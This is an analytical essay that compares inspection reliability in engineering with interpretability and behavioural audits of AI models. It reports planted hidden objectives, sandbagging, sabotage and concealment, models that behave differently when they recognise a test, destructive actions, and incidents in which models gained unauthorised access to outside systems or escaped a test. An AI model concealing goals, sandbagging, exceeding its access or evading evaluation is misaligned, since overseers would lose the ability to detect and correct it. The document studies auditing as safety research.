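The American experience was similar. After leaks from cracked pipes in 1975, the NRC made every US boiling water reactor shut down for inspection. Inspectors later missed large, already leaking cracks at the Nine Mile Point plant. In the early 1980s, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tried to fix the problem with better probes, a better procedure and training in how cracks look on the screen. According to the NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, blind tests afterwards showed little improvement. The researchers concluded that no written procedure could specify precisely how to distinguish a crack from an echo caused by the shape of the weld.

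ASME responded in 1989 with a new appendix to its code, which let companies choose their own technique as long as they proved in tests that it worked. To qualify a procedure for detecting cracks, a company has to find every planted fault within the procedure's scope, typically 30 or more. Each inspector then takes a smaller test with the procedure, on a mixture of cracked and uncracked sections. The examiners hide the identity of the specimens and never tell candidates which ones they got wrong, so that the next candidate can't learn the answers. Candidates also fail if they report too many cracks in uncracked sections.

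Cracked specimens are expensive, so the tests that inspectors take are short. The table shows how likely a poor inspector and a good one each are to find enough cracks to pass tests of different lengths.

| Cracks the inspector must find | Chance of passing with a POD of 50% | Chance of passing with a POD of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 5 | 19% | 98% |
| 5 out of 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 8 out of 10 | 5% | 99% |
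| 9 out of 10 | 1% | 91% |

These tests are too short to measure an inspector's probability of detection (POD). ASME meant them only to confirm that people with proper training and experience had the necessary skills, so how much a pass shows about an inspector depends on who takes the test. Suppose one candidate in ten has a POD of 50%, the rest have 95%, and passing requires finding at least eight of ten cracks. Only 0.6% of those who pass will be inspectors with a POD of 50%. If half the candidates have a POD of 50%, the figure rises to 5%. The NRC therefore recommended that nobody take the test without documented training and experience.

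Detection in the trials did improve. The NRC compares POD curves for stainless steel pipes from trials in 1981, 1985 and 1990 with results from the new tests up to 2001. The curve for inspectors who passed is higher than the three earlier ones. That alone would be weak evidence of improvement, since the tests had removed the people who missed the most, but the curve for everyone who took the test, including those who failed, is also higher. Better training and equipment probably explain much of this, and the prospect of a test gave companies a reason to provide both. But the trials used different specimens, so the comparison can't show how much the new rules contributed.

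It also can't show how well inspectors do at work. *An Evaluation of Human Factors Research for Ultrasonic Inservice Inspection* (Pond, Donohoo and Harris, 1998) cites research in which nuclear inspectors often did well in training and poorly in the field. Inspectors with the same equipment and procedure also got very different results. One cited study found that inspectors who tested explicit hypotheses, avoided early conclusions and did not disregard evidence succeeded much more often. This is consistent with the case of the inspectors who dismissed a growing warm spot on a fan blade as a paint flaw. The study does not prove that teaching these habits would be enough.

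Inspectors' skills may also fade. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which runs the American tests, reported in *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) that, on average, only 57% of examiners passed when they retook the test for one type of stress corrosion crack. Some may have failed through bad luck, since even a good inspector can fail a short test. But the low pass rate suggests that an old certificate is weak evidence of current ability.

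In 2012 workers at the North Anna plant in Virginia were machining the outside of a weld on a steam generator when water began to leak out. PNNL's *Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws in Primary System* (2012) describes five cracks, two of them all the way through the wall. Inspectors had recently examined the weld by hand with ultrasound and missed them. The outside of the weld was strongly tapered, a shape the industry's blind tests did not include, according to PNNL's *Final Assessment of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws in Primary* (2014). The plant's owner had instead relied on a technical justification, a written argument that the inspection would work on this particular weld. The NRC later listed the quality of that argument among the problems, along with the probe's design and the use of manual inspection.

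European countries make more use of technical justifications. Their approach comes from the European Network for Inspection Qualification (ENIQ), which nuclear companies set up in the 1990s, partly in response to the PISC results. The plant owner first specifies which flaws the inspection must find. Engineers then write a technical justification, drawing on physics, computer models and earlier experiments, and support it with practical trials. Trials of the procedure may be open, meaning inspectors know where the flaws are, while trials of the staff are usually blind. An independent body judges all the evidence together.

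An argument from physics can cover many more shapes and crack positions than engineers could practically build into test specimens, and it can explain why a method should find a flaw, not only how often it did. It can also contain a mistake that a blind test would have exposed, as North Anna suggests. ENIQ qualifications do not usually produce a POD, which makes it harder to tell whether they have improved detection. Neither system protects against a flaw that nobody specified. Before EDF found stress corrosion in its French reactors in 2021, it had been checking for thermal fatigue.

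The American tests also have gaps. In 2013 the tests for cast stainless steel, the material on which inspectors had done worst in 1981, were still not in use, and several kinds of weld remained under the old detailed rules. In a later international trial on welds between different metals, the NRC found that results still varied greatly between teams, even though conditions were easier than in a plant. These weaknesses matter more than they used to because most American plants now use risk estimates to decide which pipe welds to inspect, which makes sense only if the remaining inspections are very effective.

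### Do ordinary inspections prevent harm?

Trials on cracked steel measure how well inspections detect cracks, but they don't show whether inspections make anyone safer. The best evidence on that comes from workplace safety, where regulators have randomly chosen some of the companies they inspect.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared two groups of California companies between 1996 and 2006: 409 that the state's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection, and 409 similar ones that it had not. All were in industries with many injuries. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often.

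The study fell short of a fully randomized experiment because the researchers did not have the lists from which the regulator had drawn the companies. They had to build a comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip companies on their list. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review that shares the study's title, therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had been similar and had followed similar trends before the inspections. The study also counted injuries by compensation claims, so part of the fall could reflect injuries that workers did not report in claims.

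The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, covers 13,251 workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year of the inspection and the next three. About 80% of them were inspected, and for those the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury avoided.

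If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the federal result is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold. About a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery did not select in a given year were also inspected within three years, which probably hid part of the effect. The Californian estimate may be too high, or inspections may have worked better there. Either way, Levine (2012) was probably too confident when he told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, because he was extrapolating from a few hundred companies in one state.

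Judging by the two studies together, ordinary inspections, which cover only part of a workplace on one day, probably prevent some injuries. But the studies don't show that a workplace with a clean report is safe. An inspector may reduce injuries by finding a few hazards that the company then fixes, or by reminding managers that fines are possible. An inspection could do both and still leave most hazards in place, so it can prevent harm and also create false assurance.

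### When a clean result is worth relying on

Damage tolerance works best for faults that engineers already understand, such as fatigue cracks in aluminium, because they can measure the probability of detection (POD) on realistic examples and calculate how fast the faults grow. To rely on a clean result, engineers also need the fault to grow slowly enough to allow several inspections, and those inspections must not all miss it for the same reason. The contaminated heparin of 2008 met none of these conditions. Nobody expected the contaminant, it was in the drug from the start, and laboratories would have got the same result however many times they repeated the standard potency test.

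Engineers can make up for some missing conditions by widening margins or replacing parts on a fixed schedule. Drug manufacturers similarly test sterilisers with spores that are harder to kill than the microbes they expect. But a margin only protects against faults that someone has at least roughly anticipated.

For everything else, safety depends on what happens after inspection fails. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* counts the damaged reactor vessel as one of three barriers between the fuel and the outside world. If inspectors leave a dangerous fault in one system out of 100, and the next barrier fails one time in 100, both will fail one time in 10,000. As with repeated inspections, this is true only if the failures are independent. At Davis-Besse, the boric acid that ate through the vessel's lid also clogged the filters of the monitors that should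 have revealed the leak.

After the incident, the NRC required plant owners to inspect their reactor lids more thoroughly. Many owners then replaced the lids with ones made from alloys that resist cracking, so that safety depended less on the inspectors.

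## What interpretability audits of AI cover and find

After the PISC trials, the organisers cut up the steel assemblies and learned which flaws the inspectors had missed. AI auditors can't check their results this way on a real model, because nobody knows how to take one apart and list its goals. Researchers also have no agreed description of what deception looks like inside a model, whereas engineers can describe a fatigue crack precisely.

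A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. When it processes a text, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Auditors who have the weights can record and change any activation, which is better access than most inspectors get to a reactor, but it is harder to find out what the numbers mean.

### Looking inside a model

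A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one concept. To build a probe for deception, auditors collect texts in which the model deceives someone and others in which it is honest, and record the model's activations at one layer. They find the weighted sum of those activations that best separates the two groups. If the sum for a new text exceeds a threshold, they treat that as a sign of deception. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but produces more false alarms, as it does for inspectors looking for cracks.

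A clean result from a probe covers one concept, at the layers the auditors chose, in the texts they ran. If the activations during real deception differ from those in the staged examples, the probe may miss the deception. A positive result is ambiguous too, because activations can contain information that has little effect on the output. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards from a model's activations 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected them.

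Probes find only what auditors thought to look for. To search more widely, auditors use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum of a few parts:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers that stands for one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. There can be millions of features, but for any one text almost all f values are zero. Researchers train the network to reproduce x closely with as few active features as possible. The researchers or another AI model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

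If auditors see no suspicious features, that result covers only the features they checked, on the texts they ran. They could still miss a harmful feature with an innocent label, or something in the part of x that the sum fails to reproduce. Barez and colleagues warn that a sensible label does not prove that the model uses the feature, and that the autoencoder may reproduce the activations closely but through different steps from the model's.

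Auditors trace circuits to see how a model gets from a question to an answer. They run the model on a text, estimate how much each feature or component contributed to later ones, and keep the connections with the highest scores. For example, a feature for explosives in a middle layer might strengthen a feature for a particular chemical in a later one. A clean result covers only the strong connections on the texts the auditors tried. Many weak connections could still combine to produce dangerous behavior, and the model may have a backup route that operates only in other situations.

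Auditors use interventions to check whether a suspected part of the model affects the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In steering, they calculate the average difference in activations between two kinds of text, such as honest and flattering replies, and add it to the activations while the model is writing. If the output changes as they predicted, they have good evidence that the part matters. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or a backup may have done the same job. Interventions are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching, since auditors have to choose what to change.

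*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that puts activations into words. The researchers train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. An accurate rebuild shows that the description carried much of the information. But the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

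### The partial coverage issue

Barez and colleagues use the name "partial coverage issue" for the danger that auditors examine some of a model's computations and draw a conclusion about all of them. With the 30% coverage in their example and a prior risk of 10%, even flawless tools would leave a risk of 7.2%. With a more realistic POD of 90%, coverage times POD is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and the remaining risk is:

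0.1 × (1 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.27) = 7.5%

Doubling coverage to 60% would lower the risk to 4.9%, a much larger reduction than auditors would get from perfecting their tools. Complete coverage with a POD of 90% would lower it to 1.1%.

The example overstates the audit's coverage because it counts only the parts of the model examined, not the inputs tried. A dangerous circuit may be active only for certain inputs, and auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Suppose they examine 30% of the computations, and their texts have a 50% chance of activating the circuit if it exists. If examining the circuit and activating it are independent, the effective coverage is 15%, and the risk that the circuit exists is still 8.8% after a clean result.

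Barez and colleagues also imagine a team that picks 1,000 features that seem relevant to malicious behaviour and checks them after safety training. The team finds that none contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. If the autoencoder has a million features, the team has examined 0.1% of them. That sample could still cover most of the risk if the team chose well, but the team would not have picked a harmful feature whose label looks harmless.

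In a real audit, nobody knows what share of the places where a fault could lie has been examined. The engineer at Davis-Besse could estimate that cameras reached 50–60% of the reactor's lid because he knew how big the lid was. Auditors of an AI model can count the weights or features they have examined, or calculate how closely an autoencoder reproduces the activations, but neither figure measures that share. If the autoencoder reproduces 95% of the variation in the activations, deception could depend on the other 5%. This is hard to fix because, as Barez and colleagues point out, any explanation simple enough for people to follow discards some detail. To judge how much that detail matters, researchers would need to understand the original computation, which is what the explanation was meant to help them do.

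Careful researchers have overestimated how much they had explained about even very small networks. In 2023, researchers published an account of how networks learn a task from group theory, a branch of algebra. Others argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Language models are far larger, and the most detailed methods require a lot of computation. For a model with nine billion weights, training the networks that researchers use to trace circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time.

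Auditors can still report exactly where they looked. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of scores. Such a statement is accurate and other auditors can check it, but readers cannot tell from it how much of the risk those connections carry.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can avoid measuring coverage by testing the whole audit at once: they train a hidden behaviour into a model and see how often auditors find it. The success rate estimates the product of coverage and POD, and the formula uses only that product. The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones.

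In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective, which was to seek high scores from the system that graded it, even at the expense of what its developers wanted. Anthropic also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

Success by three of four teams is weak evidence of a high detection rate. If each team had only a 25% chance of success, at least three of the four would still succeed about 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 25%. Even if there were a good reason to exclude the team that failed, the bound would rise only to 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. At a detection rate of 37%, a clean result would lower a prior risk of 10% to 6.5%. The bound also applies to only one hidden objective. Adding more teams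 would not change that, just as adding inspectors to a trial with a single crack would not make it cover other cracks.

AI agents can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, so Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If a single success were enough, four independent attempts would do about as well (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to the agents' successes. Anthropic had used this model to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

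Auditors can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which were sandbagging, or scoring below their true ability on tests. A second team tried to identify the two sandbagging models. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. When it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Probes gave better evidence of sandbagging than the models' outputs did, but they caused some of the false alarms. The study had too few models to estimate a detection rate.

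Evidence can also disappear after an audit has found it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. This audit studies behaviour and does not look inside the model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent tested these three and two harmless models, and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then spent up to two hours on the results and identified all five models correctly.

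The agent's overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. The harmless models also behaved erratically at times, which made the average scores hard to tell apart. The human auditor succeeded by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Someone who read only the overall report would have cleared two models that had openly stated their intention to do harm.

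### AuditBench

The largest set of planted faults is a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, which contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that demonstrate it or on fictional documents that describe it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. They used a milder method, which shows the model examples of good concealment, and a stricter one, which also penalises disclosure. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

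An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the results across all 56 models.

| Tools the agent had, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
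| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of the three techniques above, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. They made little difference on models that had the same concealment training but had learned from demonstrations. On models with the stricter concealment training, agents that used these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that only chatted.

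This counts against the idea that looking inside is most useful when a model hides something, but the tools were only part of the problem. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. A better agent might have done more with the same tools. Models steered towards honesty also often reported faults they did not have, and the agents followed up these false leads.

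Agents also found different faults with different tools. Agents who chatted with a model identified its strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With records of earlier tests, they identified the concern for animal welfare 37 times and the habit of agreeing 41 times. In one version of the model, agents identified scepticism about AI regulation once in 16 attempts by chatting, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 times with a tool that describes activations in words. With two of the techniques that relied on a helper model, they succeeded 15 times. No tool that used activations helped agents discover the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff.

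The type of training mattered as much as the tool. On the easiest models, the best tool had a success rate of 86.6%. On the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter concealment training, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If finding nothing counted as a clean result, it would lower a prior risk of 10% to 1.5% at the 86.6% success rate, but only to 8.0% at the 22.2% rate. Auditors of a real model do not know which rate is closer to their own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks built around one kind of training "risk building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets".

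Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a harmless model. Such false positives could be common, because each investigation allows ten guesses.

Some of the planted faults may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The paper's own detection method then worked on all seven, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 65%. Leaving out the weak cases ensured that any miss would be a failure to detect a behaviour the model really had, but it also removed the faults that are probably hardest to find.

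Planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed gradually in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones. Aircraft engineers had a similar problem with notches cut by an electric spark, but they could compare the notches with real fatigue cracks, whereas AI researchers have few confirmed natural examples.

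### What developers report

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. In its recent cards, Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to explain behaviour that other tests have already revealed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that during similar actions by that model, features for concealment and breaking rules were often active, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them.

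Findings like these do not depend on full coverage. An inspector who finds one crack can reject a part without examining the rest of it. The findings could still be wrong if a feature's label is misleading or the model does not use the feature, but auditors can check for both with interventions. Coverage becomes critical when a developer wants to claim that something is absent.

Interpretability has also given developers reason to doubt their behavioural tests. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. Anthropic later measured how common this was in Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined the conversations from an automated behavioural audit, and another model scored them. In 43% of the conversations,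 the scores indicated that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently at other times, much like a factory that knows when inspectors are coming. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising tests changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

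Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies across many situations. Four arguments support this conclusion, but each is weaker than the conclusion itself. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" given either its alignment assessment or its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given either what it knows about how training can go wrong or how it trained these models.

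Several moderate arguments can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, just as several mediocre inspections can together find nearly every crack. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both the alignment assessment and Anthropic's experience with earlier models could be weaker evidence. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, saying that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

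On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

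The search for these incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. As at Mihama, the search had left out items from the category it was supposed to cover.

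Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to a Claude model for closer review. The other 98% received only the first scan, so the result depends heavily on how well that scan worked. The scan picked up all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test.

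### A diagnostic scan or one layer among several

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability could become something like a diagnostic scan for AI models and offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a deceptive model can produce whatever output its testers want to see, but faking the computations that produce the output would be much harder.

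Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to share this view but argued against it the same year. He agreed that behavioural tests are unreliable, but thought interpretability has equally deep problems. Current tools make errors, and models use the same numbers to represent many concepts. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, since nobody knows whether auditors would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model.

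One reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden there. This might work, but researchers were nowhere near that level of understanding. One researcher estimated at the time that the best explanations accounted for no more than half of the small parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda also doubted that thousands of pieces that looked harmless individually would necessarily be harmless together.

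The experiments with planted faults give mixed evidence on this disagreement. In AuditBench, tools that used activations did worst on the models with the strictest concealment training, which counts against Amodei's view. The sandbagging test supports his view, because probes gave better evidence than the models' outputs did. Interpretability may have a larger advantage with commercial models than in these experiments, because commercial models' answers may reveal less. Companies put much more effort into making a product's answers sound friendly and harmless than researchers put into a test model.

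Nanda still wanted auditors to use interpretability, because it can catch some problems that other methods miss. Suppose a behavioural audit finds half of all dangerous models. A clean result would lower the risk that a model is dangerous from 10% to 5.3%. Suppose auditors then add the interpretability audit from the earlier example, which finds 27%. If its misses are independent of the first audit's, a second clean result would lower the risk to 3.9%. But if it finds only models that the first audit would have caught, the risk stays at 5.3%. A weak audit can therefore be useful if it fails for different reasons, so researchers should measure which faults each method misses as well as how many.

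Nanda made an exception for the possibility that large numbers of AI systems would do interpretability research, because he felt unable to predict the results. AI agents already do much of the work in the audits described here, which makes the exception more important than it was in 2025. They also make it easier to repeat tests with planted faults. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, calls for validating measurements of a model's internals before using them as safety metrics.

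Konrad and colleagues think that a company's permission to deploy a model should not depend on a scan alone, even a perfect one. A scan can show how the model works, but the decision also depends on what people will use the model for, who will monitor it, and who can withdraw permission if something goes wrong.

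## Which lessons carry over to interpretability audits

Engineers learned to rely on incomplete inspections by measuring what inspectors miss and planning for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites nuclear power, banking and drug manufacturing as precedents for letting outside assessors work inside AI companies. These precedents concern how to organise inspections. The technical lessons need to be considered separately, because an AI model differs from a pipe or a vial in ways that affect some steps of an inspection more than others.

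### Sampling inputs instead of units

A sterility test on 20 vials is weak evidence about the rest of the batch because any vial could be the contaminated one. AI auditors don't have this problem because every copy of a model has the same weights, so examining one copy is as good as examining them all. But the copies also share any fault. A hidden objective would be present wherever the developer runs the model, whereas a crack usually endangers one aircraft. If the developer uses a second copy to monitor the first, both may fail in the same way.

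Auditors do have to sample inputs, and the arithmetic of sterility testing applies to those samples. Suppose they pick 10,000 of a model's conversations with users at random and find no deception. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the model deceives users in no more than three conversations in 10,000. If users have ten million conversations a day, that limit still allows 3,000 deceptive ones daily. Lowering it to one a day would take a random sample of 30 million conversations with no deception found.

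Samples of that size may be feasible because AI agents can do the reading. Anthropic had a Claude model review 9.2 million transcripts in its search for cybersecurity incidents. But the rule of three only works for a random sample, and auditors' test conversations differ from ordinary use. Even a random sample of any realistic size would miss misbehavior that occurs only in response to one very rare phrase.

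Drug manufacturers got round their sampling problem by validating the steriliser instead of testing more vials. The closest counterpart for AI is to examine how the company trained the model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from an organisation that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

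- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so
- the model never tried it while the company was using it internally
- the company would detect any reasoning about it.

Clean test results support only the second claim. The first claim, about training, comes closest to validating a process, but the resemblance is weak. Nobody has measured how much a given kind of training lowers the chance of a hidden objective, so the claim is more like Salk's extrapolation than the validation of a steriliser.

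### Detection rates for planted and natural faults

Aircraft engineers measured the probability of detection (POD) in blind trials on cracked parts, and AI researchers use almost the same method with planted faults. The results are harder to use in AI because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and researchers have few confirmed examples of natural faults.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about 91% of the responses such a probe flags will be honest. The scenarios were realistic but staged, so the experiment doesn't show how often the probes would catch unstaged deception.

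It can also be unclear what a high-scoring probe has detected. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) warns in its subtitle that detecting harmful inputs does not validate a model's behaviour. In one of its examples, a probe of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 0.923, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only partly passed separate checks on text length and on more natural data. The length check matters because a probe can score well just by responding to long texts if the harmful examples happen to be longer.

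Auditors can set error rates in advance for some claims about a model's internals. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) does this for claims that a certain number of attention heads, the components that move information between words, are enough for a task. Auditors keep intervening on the model until the evidence justifies certifying the claim, with no more than a 5% chance of certifying a false one. The method was first tested in 171,000 audits of 855 claims known to be false, and 163 of those audits, or about 0.1%, certified the claim. In a later test on a live model, where nobody knew which claims were true, the method certified 220 of 223 claims, and a short pilot had predicted how much testing each would need.

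This is close to what ASME asks of ultrasonic inspectors, but the claims are different. Showing that ten heads are enough for a task does not show that the rest of the model is harmless. Thorough checks can also require many interventions. Each certificate took between 32 and about 45,000, and any fixed limit will leave some true claims uncertified. Auditors who quadruple the limit can at best halve the share of claims they leave uncertified.

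### No agreed list of faults

Unlike inspectors at European nuclear plants, AI auditors have no agreed list of faults to look for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names four broad categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Hidden objectives are a form of unintended behaviour, and nobody knows how many kinds there are. The lesson about scope therefore applies even more strongly to AI, but the usual remedy of adding each newly discovered fault to the list will probably help less.

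A remedy from drug testing may transfer better. Seth and Sankarapu propose comparing a model before and after training, much as analysts now compare samples with genuine heparin. Auditors could look for any change without first deciding what kind of fault to expect. But the earlier version would have to be sound, and nobody can certify a model as a reference the way chemists certify heparin. Training also changes a model in many harmless ways, so auditors would have to sort through false leads.

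Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole system. An interpretability audit examines only the model, so it could not have found the configuration error in the test setup behind Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic reports that the same outside partner built the tests in all four cases.

An audit can also come too late. Outside testers have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development, so a better inspection on the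 same date would not have helped, as with the MD-11's engine mounts.

### Assessors who depend on the developer

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more violations once factories no longer chose or paid them and other engineers repeated some of their readings. AI developers still choose their outside assessors and decide what they may see. This lesson carries over more directly than the technical ones because it concerns the inspectors rather than what they inspect.

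Evaluators' access improved quickly in 2026, from a low starting point. In March, the evaluator METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

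In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe what followed. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
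| Access | Employee-like for six METR staff | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer block publication, which is a real change. It had that right when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed its August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it made no redactions. Anthropic still has a lot of control, as *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out.

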